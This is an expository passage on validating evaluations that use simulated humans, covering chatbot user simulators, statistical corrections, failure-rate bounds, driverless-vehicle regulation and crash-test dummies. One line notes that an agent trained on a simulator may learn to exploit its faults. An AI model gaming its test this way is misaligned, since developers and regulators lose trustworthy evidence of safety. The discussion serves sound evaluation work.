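People fill in missing information too. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) discusses a hiring experiment in which human participants might also guess an unstated going wage from the wages that applicants ask for. This is a fair defense of simulations that fill in beliefs, which a real experiment can change. It doesn't cover the drift in the coaching example, because a real person's race or past fitness stays the same whichever chatbot they talk to.

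Lin and colleagues didn't run the same experiments with people, so they can't tell how wrong the simulated comparisons were, or whether the remedy made them more accurate. A comparison with a low drift score may still be unfair, because the questions may not cover the trait that changed. But the check is easy to run, and developers could add it to most chatbot comparisons. Drift is probably a smaller problem in τ-bench, whose instructions specify the customer's wishes in detail, than in tests that give the model only a brief persona.

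### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

A developer who has a large simulation and a small human study can combine them through *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the basic estimate:

average of all simulated results + average of (human result − simulated result) on a paired sample.

In a chatbot test, a pair could be one task that both a person and a simulated user have attempted with the same agent. Suppose the agent succeeds on 78% of 10,000 tasks with simulated users. The developer picks 300 of those tasks at random and gives them to people. On those 300 tasks, the agent succeeds 62% of the time with people and 77% of the time with simulated users. The estimated success rate with real users is 78 + (62 − 77) = 63%.

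The simulator is 15 points too optimistic, but this error appears in both simulated averages, so the correction removes it. The developer doesn't need to know why the simulator is wrong, but the paired tasks must be representative of the others. For this reason, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which applies the method to robots, selects the environments for real trials at random.

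The correction removes bias but adds noise. If human and simulated results vary equally and there are far more simulations than people, the variance of the basic estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of an estimate from the human results alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.4 times as large, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation.

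*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the simulation a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

human average + λ × (average of all simulated results − simulated average on the paired tasks).

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human results. When simulations far outnumber people, the best λ is the correlation ρ multiplied by the ratio of the human to the simulated standard deviation. If the two standard deviations are equal, the best λ is ρ. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 gives 62 + 0.3 × (78 − 77) = 62.3%, so the simulation barely changes the human result of 62%.

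With the best weight and many simulations, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times the variance from the human results alone. The estimate is then as precise as one from a human sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large.

| Correlation between paired results | Value of the human sample | 300 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 400 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 833 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 3,077 |

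In the example, a sample of 300 people alone has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 5.2 points, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 3.3. Running more simulations can't reduce it further, because these figures already assume an unlimited number.

Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far improved estimates of human behaviour only slightly. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend treating people as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. Another project gained up to 14% with 100 human answers to social surveys.

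Chatbot tests may do no better. In SimulatorArena, the correlations between simulated and human ratings of individual conversations were 0.36 and 0.33. At those levels, adding simulated ratings would improve an estimate about as much as collecting roughly 12% to 15% more human ratings. The much higher correlations for averages across groups of conversations don't increase this gain, because the method pairs individual results.

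Simulations of driving can do much better. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired real drives with simulated versions that a neural network had reconstructed from recordings. The correlations were above 0.9, and for one measure, the closest distance at intersections, 138 real samples became as informative as 807. But reproducing a recorded drive is much easier than predicting what a person will decide to do, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with simulated pedestrians who make their own decisions.

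The method also requires that the developer hasn't tuned the simulator on the paired sample, and that the people in the sample come from the population the claim is about. In *Lost in Simulation*, for example, a correction based only on speakers of Standard American English would not have corrected the much larger error for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If each person has several conversations, the results aren't independent, and the developer needs a version of the method for grouped data, such as the one in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

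Hullman and colleagues raise the practical objection that by the time researchers have enough human data to estimate the simulator's error reliably, they may be just as happy to use the human data alone. This is often true at a correlation of 0.3. The correction is most attractive when each human result is expensive and the simulator is already good. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats this as an econometric question, similarly concludes that simulated subjects can amplify human ones but not fully replace them.

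### Rare failures

Suppose 300 people use a system and none encounters a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

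If a test with a million simulated users finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million, but only for simulated users. If real users behave in ways the simulator never produces, their failure rate could still be close to 1%.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem. If neither the human sample nor the simulation contains a failure, the method estimates a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, because it calculates the margin from the variation in the results. But a sample of 300 people with no failures can't rule out a true rate just under 1%. To show that failures affect fewer than one in 10,000 real users, a developer would need to test about 30,000 people and see no failures.

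Even a simulator that predicts some of the failures adds little. Suppose 1% of tasks end in failure with a person, and the simulation also fails on half of those tasks and on 1% of the others. By Chen and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no results, the correlation is about 0.4, and the human sample becomes only as informative as one about 1.2 times its size.

A better approach is to divide the failure rate into two parts:

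failure rate = how often the dangerous situation arises × how often the system fails in it.

Suppose a dangerous kind of request occurs in 0.2% of logged conversations with real users, and the system never fails when 300 people make such a request in a controlled study. The system then fails in less than about 1% of those situations, which is less than 0.002% of all conversations, or one in 50,000. This bound covers only the situation the developer thought to study, and it holds only if people in the study behave as real users do in that situation. When the study would be dangerous, as with people at risk of suicide, the evidence has to come from past conversations.

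A developer can still use simulations to search through millions of variations for dangerous situations in which the system fails. The developer can then check a few of those cases with people or against records of real use.

### Held-out data and revalidation

Developers should test a simulator against human data they didn't use to build it. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with different users and tasks. The COMMOTIONS simulated pedestrian passed a test like this, but Larter and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrians with the same people whose data they had used to fit them.

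Testing a simulator on separate data matters more when a developer has tried many versions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared 252 ways of setting up simulated survey participants and found that a very small number of choices could dramatically change how well the simulated participants matched real ones. Trying many set-ups is sensible, but the one that scores best will usually look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 simulators all overestimate an agent's success by 10 points, and each measurement of that error has an independent standard error of three points. The best of the 20 will appear, on average, to be only about 4.4 points too high. Testing it again on new people would, on average, show the full 10-point error.

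Language models are also difficult to validate because their training data may include the human results used to check them. A model that has memorised a published study can reproduce its findings without being able to predict those of a new study. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model against human data collected after its training ended. Hullman and colleagues describe another solution, in which researchers list every scenario that a claim should cover and pick some at random to test with people. They use one part of that sample to choose the simulator's instructions and the other to measure its accuracy. The measurement applies to the whole list even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, because a random sample should contain memorised scenarios in about the same proportion as the list.

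A validation result can also go out of date when any part of the test changes:

- **The system.** A new agent may ask different questions or make different mistakes, and a simulator that responded realistically to the old agent may not do so with the new one. The risk is greater if the developer trained the agent on the simulator, because the agent may have learned to exploit its faults.
- **The simulator.** A company that updates the language model behind a simulated user may change the results of tests that rely on it, even if the developer leaves the instructions alone.
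- **The population.** A simulator validated with one group of users needs another check before a developer relies on it for a different country, dialect or age group.

Zhou and colleagues want developers to report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same when people repeat a sample of the simulated tasks. The sample can't be too small. With 100 people and a success rate around 62%, the margin of error is about 9.5 points either way, so a simulator's error could grow from 15 points to 20 without the developer noticing. With 400 people, the margin is just under five points, which is barely enough to detect that change.

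## What regulators now ask of evidence from simulated humans

Vehicle regulation covers simulated humans in two ways. First, regulators ask manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, including the simulated pedestrians and drivers that the tested car meets. Second, regulators compare automated cars with a competent and careful human driver, so someone has to work out what this benchmark driver would do. Regulators of medical products have a more general method, in which the amount of checking a model needs depends on the decisions it is used to support.

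### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the systems that drive fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it covered vehicles that operate within a set area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in particular car parks. The Commission has since amended it, and the current version dates from March 24, 2026.

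The manufacturer has to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it doesn't increase overall risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. Because the comparison is with the safety of real drivers, a manufacturer can use accident records without simulating a driver.

Because automated driving is so complex, the regulation supplements its performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation. The regulation also includes criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. Simulated pedestrians and drivers are part of the surroundings, so an assessment of the whole toolchain should cover them.

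*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guidance document from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, devotes about 30 pages to this credibility assessment. It covers how the manufacturer manages and describes its simulation, then verification and validation. In engineering, *verification* checks that a program does what its designers intended, and *validation* checks its results against the real world. CARLA's built-in pedestrian could pass verification by walking to its destination at the set speed, but fail validation because people don't cross roads that way.

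Following the guidance is one accepted way to comply, but manufacturers may use another. Its main text doesn't cover the paragraphs about driving in ordinary and critical traffic, although an appendix explains how to generate traffic scenarios.

Manufacturers have even more freedom to decide how safe is safe enough. They set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, data on the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of technology. The regulation gives one indicative figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example and that a manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead.

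The choice of unit can greatly change how strict a limit is. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed five deaths per billion kilometres, while a car averaging 100 km/h would be allowed one. The manufacturer also chooses the human-driven services used for comparison, and must justify how it derives its criteria from the data.

A target this low also makes simulation hard to avoid, since a hundred vehicles would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a death to confirm it with 95% confidence. If the manufacturer makes up the missing hours in simulation, the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

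### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving, one for each of the two treaties it works under. The texts have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

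| | Global Technical Regulation 26 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established on June 24, 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Next step | Each country considers putting some or all of it into national law | Adopted automatically unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of July 30, 2026 |

The US, the UK, the EU, China and Japan were among the 12 parties that voted for the global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Regulation 185 could enter into force at the end of January 2027, according to a treaty notice by the United Nations (2026). Until then, neither text binds a manufacturer directly.

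Both texts depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

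Safety cases suit evidence from simulated humans fairly well. A manufacturer that assumes simulated pedestrians resemble real ones ought to state and support that assumption in its safety case, whereas a pass mark can hide it. But the assessor has to know enough about pedestrians to notice when the support is weak.

### What manufacturers have to document about a simulation

*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, an engineer at rFpro, which sells driving simulators, summarises the draft global regulation's requirements. Manufacturers would have to describe each toolchain, including its scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They would also have to estimate its numerical errors, review the validation tests, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of realism, but the quality of the simulation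 had to be in proportion to the risk.

The title is premature because no country had to apply the draft, and London's employer benefits if manufacturers believe it. The documentation duties are real, though, and the forum made one of them more explicit just before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a June 10 amendment, included in the text the countries approved, that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

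An honest statement of scope for the COMMOTIONS simulated pedestrian, as tested in CARLA, might read "a single adult approaching a zebra crossing, with one car and no other traffic." An assessor could then see that results with this pedestrian are no evidence about a child who runs out between queuing cars.

The demand for error estimates is easier to meet for simulated vehicles than for simulated people. An engineer can brake a real car from 50 km/h, measure the stopping distance, and compare it with the simulated one. A pedestrian facing a five-second gap in traffic may cross or wait, and another may do the opposite, so the engineer learns little about the model's error from a single encounter. The manufacturer has to compare how often simulated and real people cross at each gap size, preferably for different kinds of people.

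London's account of rFpro's validation shows how easily pedestrian behaviour can be left out. The company validates the physics of weather and light, the objects in the scene, and the sensors. The objects include pedestrians, whose materials reflect light as they would in reality. This helps establish whether a camera would detect a pedestrian, but not whether the pedestrian would step into the road. That is reasonable for a company that supplies the virtual world, as long as another supplier or the manufacturer validates the behaviour.

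One annex of the global regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to the forum's session reports. Such a list helps a manufacturer decide what to include in its tests, but it can't show how often people do each thing or how they respond when the car slows down.

### Objections to the simulation rules

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the US, supported the global regulation but called its rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive". It objected that the rules sometimes covered the qualifications of individual staff, and that they set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation, so a manufacturer could be required to keep testing with no defined end point.

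The second complaint matters more for simulated people. Under a general duty to validate the COMMOTIONS pedestrian, a manufacturer using it couldn't know whether the existing experiments, with 60 people and 32 pairs, were enough. But any fixed number would be arbitrary without a stated use, since 60 people may be plenty for comparing two braking settings and far too few for estimating how often a rare collision happens.

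Engineers don't yet have a common measure of simulation quality, though one would help. London writes that a simulation's accuracy depends entirely on how the user configures it, which makes toolchains very hard to compare. An industry group is working on standard measures.

The first complaint is weaker, at least for simulated people. Someone trained in vehicle dynamics may not notice that a simulated pedestrian was fitted to and tested on the same people, so asking who built and checked the model is a sensible, if indirect, precaution.

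UN working groups are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a guide that presents explanations and examples alongside the legal text and covers the credibility of simulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission presented a paper on testing and credibility in October 2026 that identified issues the first versions of the rules had not addressed. In the same month, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Manufacturers could therefore have to meet requirements that assessors have no instructions for checking.

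These rules may also spread to other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to base general rules for virtual testing on the automated driving texts. Participants had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility, or on what skills auditors need.

A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, the simulation tools used to test such systems. Unlike in a driverless car, the person at the wheel remains responsible and has to supervise the system constantly, so a simulation of the whole car may also need a model of the driver. If that simulated driver always pays attention, the test will miss the crashes that happen when a real driver looks away.

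### A careful driver without a formula

The draft global regulation required automated driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 pairs a similar standard with two model drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft neither defines the baseline nor specifies how a manufacturer would show that its system matches it. It pointed out that researchers are still working on a measurable human benchmark, and warned against writing one into law too early.

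According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, an approach based on behaviour, or something else. The document also summarises a fuller proposal, in which the careful driver is a general concept, no approach counts as better than another, and manufacturers may combine several.

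A reference driver is usually a benchmark driver like the one Waymo uses, or data on how a population of drivers performs. In a behaviour-based approach, the test is presumably whether the car does what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near children. Combining the two would make sense for a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the car's emergency braking could be compared with a reference driver's, and its approach speed with observations of careful drivers.

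The freedom to choose also lets manufacturers hold themselves to different standards. If one adopted Regulation 157's reaction-time model as its reference driver and another adopted the Fuzzy Safety Model, the first could excuse a collision that the second had to prevent, and both could claim to match a careful human. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to choose the more lenient model.

The fuller proposal addresses part of this because manufacturers would have to select, process and interpret data on drivers appropriately. For example, a manufacturer might fit a reference driver to the near-crash recordings that Olleja and colleagues used. It would then have to explain why the mostly young Americans in those recordings represent careful drivers in the country where it wants to sell the car.

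Regulation 157 lends some support to the Alliance's warning about premature rules, since one of the models written into it typically brakes half a second later than the drivers who avoided a crash. But researchers discovered this because the formulas were public. If manufacturers keep their reference drivers inside confidential safety cases, outsiders can't test them in the same way, and errors could last longer.

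### Evidence after approval

Monitoring after release gives regulators evidence that doesn't depend on a simulation. The EU regulation specifies data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use, and the UN texts rely heavily on similar reporting. If simulated pedestrians were unrealistic, vehicles might have more near misses on the road than the simulation predicted.

Regulators need measures that can indicate danger before many crashes have happened. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two candidates on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832).

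This is encouraging, but all the drivers were human. An automated car that reacts faster may follow more closely without being more dangerous, so the same distance could indicate a different level of risk. Monitoring also can't replace validation before release, because other road users have already faced the risk by the time the data arrive.

### The American position

The US voted for the global technical regulation, but the vote doesn't make it American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so gives the UN forum written notice of the reason.

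Adoption would be awkward in the US for two reasons given by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying to an authority for approval, and federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can determine whether they comply. A duty to match a competent and careful driver isn't objective and measurable unless someone defines that driver. American law therefore creates more pressure for a fixed benchmark than the European system does, although the Alliance wants measurable tests for particular scenarios rather than a comparison with a human.

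NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It began collecting comments on July 31, 2026 and plans to accept them for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, behavioural abilities, and validation with advanced testing methods. NHTSA can also examine how a car behaved after a collision, as it is doing in Santa Monica.

### How medical regulators decide how much checking a model needs

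The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit way of deciding how rigorous a simulation has to be. Its 2023 guidance on computational models of medical devices draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. After stating the question and the context of use, the manufacturer assesses how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The standard calls the combination *model risk*. The higher the model risk, the more thoroughly the manufacturer has to verify and validate the model. The European guideline on models in drug development works similarly.

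Tests of AI systems would fall into the scheme roughly as follows.

| Use of the simulated humans | Influence | Consequence | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers help choose a chatbot's greeting, before a trial with real shoppers | Low | Low | Little |
| Simulated shoppers alone decide the greeting | High | Low | Moderate |
| Simulated pedestrians help find faults in a car, and other tests decide its release | Low | High | Moderate |
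| Simulated people in crisis provide the only evidence for releasing a counselling chatbot | High | High | Most |

A simulated pedestrian can therefore need little checking when engineers use it to find faults, because they can reproduce those faults by other means, but it can need a great deal of checking when they use it to show that no faults remain.

A developer can also lower the model risk without improving the model, by gathering evidence that doesn't depend on it. If a small supervised trial with real users would stop a harmful chatbot before its general release, a wrong simulation has less influence on the final decision. But the trial has to be able to detect the harm. Fifty conversations with untroubled users would hardly reduce the influence of a simulation meant to show how the chatbot handles a suicidal user.

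V&V 40 also distinguishes how well a model matches the validation data from how relevant those data are to the intended use. For example, evidence that simulated patients answer a doctor's questions plausibly is relevant to a system that interviews patients, but much less relevant to chatbots like those in the Oxford trial.

The scheme applies to simulated patients only by analogy, because the FDA's guidance excludes standalone data-driven models. The exclusion has a practical basis, because an engineer can check the equations and numerical errors in a model of an implant one by one, but a language model has no equation for how a frightened person describes chest pain. A chatbot that isn't a medical device falls outside the guidance altogether.

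## How much weight such evidence should carry

Researchers disagree about how much weight results with simulated humans should carry. Some treat simulated people as a standard instrument, as car makers treat crash-test dummies. Others use them to find faults, but not to show that a system has none. The strictest researchers want trials with real people before anyone makes a claim about people.

### Simulated people as a standard instrument

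A standard simulator would let every developer run the same test cheaply and repeatedly. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, argue that a simulator wouldn't have to be perfect to be useful, and that a flawless one would be about as hard to build as human-level AI. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) calls user simulation a critical method for assessing safety and lists avoiding human trials as an advantage.

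Balog and Zhai are mainly concerned with speeding up AI development, where a misleading result may only waste some work. They also concede that language models often know more than the average person and so fail to reproduce ordinary gaps in knowledge. Those gaps may cause the very harm a safety test is meant to detect.

Like simulated humans, crash-test dummies are imperfect, yet regulators rely on them. In *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025) compare personas played by language models to crash dummies, but offer the results as material for experts to review rather than as firm predictions.

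### How researchers validate crash-test dummies

A crash-test dummy's sensors record forces and movements, and researchers have to work out which injuries those readings correspond to. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), they put a dummy and a human cadaver through matching impacts and compare the results. They use these pairs to build an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury at each reading. The dummy's ribs don't have to break when a person's would, as long as the readings reliably predict injury.

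NHTSA also checks that different copies of a dummy respond alike. For the THOR-05F, a new dummy representing a small woman, it analysed more than 570 tests from its own laboratory and three outside laboratories.

American regulation has used crash test dummies since the 1970s, but the early designs centred on a midsize man, and designers scaled him down to represent a small woman. NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview* rates the current small female dummy as good at reproducing the human response of the head, but poor for the neck, shoulder, chest, abdomen and legs. It rates the THOR-05F as good or excellent for all six. The THOR-05F's injury criteria are still unfinished, and NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that new-car testing isn't expected to include it until 2027 or 2028.

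Rear-impact tests have a similar gap, because they use a dummy modeled on an average man to represent all adults. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested average female and male dummies in two car seats that had protected men's and women's necks differently in real crashes. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, so results from one could not substitute for results from the other.

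Imperfect dummies have still been useful. NHTSA credits safety standards based on older dummies with protecting occupants of both sexes. In similar crashes, women's risk of death was 18.3% higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but only 6.3% higher in cars from 2010 to 2020, before the THOR-05F was in regular use. The same history also shows that an instrument can remain standard for decades while representing half the population badly. Repeating the standard test could not have exposed this flaw, because finding it requires data from women's bodies and real crashes.

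### Where a behavioural model differs from a physical one

Cadaver tests that validate a crash-test dummy for one car are informative about another, because the dummy's chest responds the same way whenever the same load is applied in the same way. A study that validates simulated users for one chatbot may not carry over to a new one, because users respond to what the chatbot writes, and the new chatbot may write something that no one in the study ever read. People also change their habits as they get used to chatbots, so the study would go out of date much sooner than the cadaver tests.

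The regression lines from the Oxford trial are the closest thing to an injury risk curve for simulated patients. Bean and colleagues found that the lines for naming medical conditions were almost flat. A clear slope would have let a developer convert simulated results into human ones, even with quite unrealistic simulated patients.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the crash-dummy comparison using 30 tests based on 15 studies of people. Twelve language models scored between 50 and 64 out of 100 on average, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher. These averages are hard to interpret because the behaviour tests give higher scores to larger effects in the right direction, rather than to more accurate ones. If people did something 1.4 times as often in one condition as in another, a simulation that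 matched them exactly would score only 54.

A more informative individual test was based on a finding that people disclose more when a website links to its privacy policy. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, almost all of 100 simulated users gave false information whether or not the link was there. With personas written for the specific situation, all 100 did so without the link and only 21 with it. A developer could conclude that the link was useless or very effective, depending on the personas.

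### Failures as leads

Using simulated people to find faults is easier to defend. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) supports their cautious use in exploratory research, where finding possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Li and colleagues think current simulations are believable enough to suggest how a product might fail, but not accurate enough to estimate how often.

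Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a test in which one chatbot responded to a scenario about sexual assault with "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." A clinician can recognise that reply as harmful without knowing whether the simulated teenager was typical. The same study found that general-purpose chatbots failed to refer users to help in about 25% of conversations. That figure is less reliable because it depends on which crises the researchers chose and how the simulated teenagers described them.

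Some failures are false alarms. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers who invent facts or leave early, which can make a competent agent fail. But a developer can check a failure by reading the transcript, looking for similar cases in real conversations, or giving the system the same request in a real person's words.

### What a pass is worth

When an agent passes, the developer has no failure to investigate. In one example from *UserProxyBench*, the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent passes without doing the part of the task the test was meant to examine. The most common fault in the simulated customers hardly affected the agents' scores, so a developer who looked only at scores would probably miss it.

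How reassuring a pass should be depends on the simulator's coverage, meaning the chance that it would expose a serious fault if there were one. Suppose the probability of such a fault before the test is p, the coverage is c, and the test raises no false alarms. After a pass, the probability of a fault is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a system has a safety failure. If the simulation has 90% coverage, meaning a 90% chance of exposing the failure if it exists, a pass reduces that 20% to 2.4%. With 50% coverage it falls to 11%, and with 10% coverage only to 18%. A developer could estimate coverage by checking how many failures already known from real use the simulator reproduces, although undiscovered failures may be harder to trigger.

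This asymmetry doesn't apply to benchmark drivers. If a car does worse than Regulation 157's Fuzzy Safety Model, the car may have a fault, or the model may be too cautious. The meaning of both a pass and a failure therefore depends on how well the model represents a careful driver.

Regulators cannot disregard passes in simulated tests altogether, because nobody can stage thousands of real emergencies with children. A pass deserves some weight if the developer has evidence of the simulator's coverage, but very little if the only evidence is a large number of simulated conversations.

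### Requiring trials with people

Bean and colleagues want systematic testing with real users before chatbots give medical advice to the public. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), their senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Their results are the best argument for it, because neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted where people went wrong.

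Extending that requirement to every claim about people would be harder to justify. Medicines go through laboratory tests before patients take them, so the comparison with medicine allows for simulation as an earlier stage of testing. Trials are also slow compared with AI development, as the age of the Oxford trial's chatbots shows. A trial of that size would probably miss a failure that affects one user in 10,000.

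Zhou and colleagues take a middle position. They keep simulation for broad comparisons but require separate checks with people for claims about real users. That seems the most reasonable general rule, but how extensive those checks should be depends on the claim.

### A trial with 153 novices

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to test with people, but a sensitive subject isn't always one of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused to make a dangerous virus. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,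 without the usual safety classifiers.

To keep the study safe, the researchers had participants try to produce a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent protein instead of a dangerous virus, and do the steps as separate tasks rather than as one complete project. Everyone had safety training. An ethics board approved the plan, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, each had a representative on the advisory board, but they had no authority over the study's design.

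| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecast for completing the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actually completed them | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models had done well on written biology tests, and experts expected them to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, but so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

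Hong and colleagues used real novices, so their trial doesn't directly test simulated humans. But it shows that researchers can study people in a dangerous field if they can find a harmless substitute for the danger. A test of whether an agent gives improper refunds could likewise use invented accounts. A study of suicidal people talking to a chatbot has no such substitute, because the danger is to the participants themselves.

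### Ranking two agents

Suppose a shop wants to choose between two customer-service agents and will try the winner with a small group of customers before a full release. A wrong ranking would do limited harm, so the shop can reasonably base its choice mostly on tests with simulated customers.

Real people from each of the groups of customers the shop serves should repeat a random sample of the tasks with both agents. If the agents succeed with 62% and 77% of people, testing about 145 people per agent would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 62% and 65%, the shop would need about 4,000 people per agent. It might then make more sense to treat the agents as tied and choose the cheaper one, or the one that makes fewer harmful mistakes.

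### Approving a robotaxi's collision avoidance

Simulation strongly influences the decision to approve a robotaxi, and a wrong decision could kill someone. The approval should therefore cover only situations in which people have provided evidence about the simulated humans.

If the manufacturer uses a benchmark driver, it should compare the model's reactions with those of attentive people in near-crashes or driving-simulator experiments that weren't used to build the model. If the safety claim covers pedestrians who come out from behind vehicles, some of these comparisons should include them. The manufacturer should also report results for a range of reaction times. Simulated pedestrians can be checked against virtual reality experiments and roadside recordings, which can show how often people cross, hesitate or turn back. Measurements of how fast careful drivers pass schools would supply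 what Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision left out.

If this evidence is available, good simulated results could justify supervised driving in a limited area, and low crash rates there could justify expansion. Otherwise, the simulated results would justify only more testing.

### Declaring a chatbot safe for people in crisis

Here a simulation may be the only evidence, and a mistake could lead to someone's death. Belli and colleagues, who developed the VERA-MH test, acknowledge that the quality of its conversations is limited by how well language models can imitate real users.

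A good score on such a test can support a limited claim, for instance that the chatbot didn't ignore the warning signs in the test. To call it safe for people in crisis, a developer would also need clinicians to review its replies in many real conversations that involved risk, including ones that automatic filters had missed. People who have recovered from a crisis could help write the personas and say what they would have held back. After that, a study could offer the chatbot to patients already in care, with a clinician following each conversation and ready to take over.

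If a chatbot made no serious mistake in 300 conversations with people at risk, its failure rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, and a 1% failure rate would affect 12,000 of them. The developer should report what it tested and how much uncertainty remains, and should not call the chatbot "safe" without qualification.

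### Who builds the simulator

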